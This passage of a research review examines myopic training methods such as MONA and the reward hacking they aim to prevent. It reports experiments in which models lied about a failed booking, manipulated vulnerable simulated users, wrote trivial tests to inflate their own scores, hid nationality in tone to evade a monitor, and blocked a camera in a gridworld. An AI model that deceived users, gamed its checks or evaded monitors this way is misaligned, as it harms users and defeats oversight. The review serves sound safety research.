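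None of these experiments shows how people judge unfinished reasoning, because answer checkers and other models supplied the preferences, and the main comparisons were between complete answers to the same question. Partial return and ordinary regret rank such pairs the same way, so we cannot tell from better test scores which of them describes human judgement. The psychological premise is plausible, and the delivery experiment supports it for short drives, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment with half-written proofs.

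### How a model can influence its judge

A model can win more approval by helping people or by changing how they judge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models had already been through safety training and at first behaved acceptably in almost all cases. After a few rounds, they learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views.

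In a booking task, the user could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to report a successful booking, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect in the simulated therapy test, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

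When only 2% of users in the therapy test rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect this change in behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the results do not show how often real feedback produces such behaviour. They do show that the behaviour can arise without a long horizon, since the therapy and political conversations lasted one turn. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so longer horizons could still increase harm if training methods improve.

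One of their tests does show what a longer horizon adds. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which increased the chance of good ratings later. Training each reply only on its own rating would remove this incentive, but it would not help in the therapy test, where the harmful reply itself earned the approval.

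The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and cites evidence that models become more persuasive when developers train them on whether the user was convinced. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that agreeing with users scores well in short evaluations, and mentions that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. Raters who consider only short-term effects can therefore encourage flattery, but a model that plans further ahead has more opportunities to influence its raters. To avoid both problems, a developer needs raters who consider long-term effects and a model that does not plan for later judgements.

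### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed this combination. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of adding expected later reward to the immediate reward, as an action value does, it adds the judge's opinion of how useful the action will be:

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The approval $r^A$ must not depend on what actually happens next. As in TAMER, a myopic agent relies on a person's foresight, but for a different reason. Knox and Stone wanted to avoid loops that trainers had accidentally created. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent a capable model from learning a plan whose faults its judge cannot recognise. They prove that, unlike an ordinary agent, a MONA agent gains nothing from controlling later states or rewards. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the judge about the current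 step.

The first MONA experiment used a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and the program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA leaves out the program's score when it trains the test-writing step. Both kinds of test then score 1, and the model has no reason to make the tests easier.

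Ordinary training produced programs that scored higher than MONA's on the model's own tests. On good tests that the researchers had kept back, those programs did badly and MONA's did much better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems to leave much room for improvement.

In the second test, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances more favourably than an English teacher's identical finances. The monitor detected almost none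 of this, but the model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The model trained with MONA did not base its decisions on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

The third test was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole, provided this took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

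These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about how often it matters. The researchers designed each test to include a multi-step trick, and the language-model tests had only two steps. Programs gave the approval, so it is unknown whether people could judge how useful a single step is in a long, complicated task.

### Whether the judge should see the outcome

MONA's rule that approval must not depend on real outcomes conflicts with Liang and colleagues' advice to judge in hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of hindsight in the loan task. After the first model rewrote an application, a second model that was no longer learning decided on the loan, and the quality of that decision determined the approval for the rewrite. The first model soon learned once again to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone, because this helped the second model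 score well.

The two approaches protect against different errors. In the shop, the outcome was a good measure of what the customer wanted, but the customer's prediction was unreliable. In the loan task, the measured outcome rewarded something the designers had forbidden, while a judge who ignored that outcome did not reward the hidden signal.

| Training method | What the judge considers | What the model maximises | Main weakness |
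|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training on single replies | The reply and what the rater imagines will follow | The score of one reply | The reply can create false expectations |
| Liang and colleagues | The consultation and a simulated outcome | The score of one consultation | The simulated outcome may reward a hidden trick |
| Shani and colleagues | The finished conversation | The chance that the whole conversation wins | Early replies can influence the final verdict |
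| MONA | The expected usefulness of one step, without its real outcome | The score of one step | The judge may reject good plans or approve bad steps |

There are many intermediate options. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to ask whether a step would help if the judge had to finish the task personally. A less restrictive question is how useful the step will be if the agent continues. The judge could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. But in the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid up the approval without telling anyone why. At the extreme, a judge who waits for the real result and calculates approval from it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the open question of how much dependence on outcomes MONA can tolerate.

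### Plans that the judge does not foresee

MONA's protection also limits a model's capability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. A judge who disapproved of it at the time would have trained the program not to play it. A model trained with MONA can still exceed human ability, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one, but it will rarely learn a plan whose early steps look useless to the judge.

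In Go this would only be a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed measure of success, an unexpectedly high score may come from a brilliant plan or from a trick, and the judge may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA on the models of that time, because people could still detect and correct most tricks. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They also warned that training a model over a long horizon against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

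Giving the judge more information would help them assess plans whose benefits are not obvious or immediate, but it would also make them easier to influence. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. A judge who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, but a judge who doesn't read it cannot predict the novel's effects. If the judge rejects whatever they cannot assess, the agent can only do things with obvious and immediate benefits.

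The size of a step also matters, because MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately. For a very capable model, the steps might have to be very small, so the judge would have to approve many more of them.

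### When short-horizon training produces long-horizon behaviour

Training a model on each step separately may still produce one that takes later steps into account. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and -10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it every time. Over 50 episodes, it receives 50 rewards and 49 penalties, for a total of -440, while an agent that never presses the button gets 0. A developer who trains several agents myopically but keeps the one with the highest total will therefore select an agent that gives up reward now to do better in later episodes.

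*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting always increases the reward in the current round but lowers it in the next. A truly myopic learner should always defect, yet some supposedly myopic learning algorithms learned to cooperate with their future selves. Adding an outer loop that selected among learners sometimes led to this cooperation. The game is tiny, but developers of language models also choose between versions. If they train a model on each reply separately and then release the version that keeps the most users for a month, they reward effects that last a month.

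An agent might also refrain from pressing the button without any such selection. It could reason that its earlier selves think as it does, so if it refrains, they probably refrained too. It would then give up 1 but avoid the loss of 10 that an earlier press would have caused. This argument requires an agent that reasons in a sophisticated way about its own reward. Training that rewards only the current episode would also discourage refraining, because refraining earns less within that episode.

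A far-sighted judge may encourage a model to develop long-term aims. If a programmer approves features that seem likely to attract users next year, a model can earn approval by learning to forecast next year's users and choosing features accordingly. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training for long-term goals makes a model more likely to develop aims that extend beyond the training episode. He thinks this applies to both long episodes and short ones designed to produce long-term planning. Training with MONA's approval seems to belong to the second group, although it rewards only plans that make sense to the judge.

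We therefore cannot tell from the training horizon what a model is trying to achieve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, presents a way to measure whether models pursue reward itself. It gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model that has earned approval at every step could likewise have learned an aim that its judges never intended, and their approval would not distinguish that aim from the intended one until the two led to different actions.
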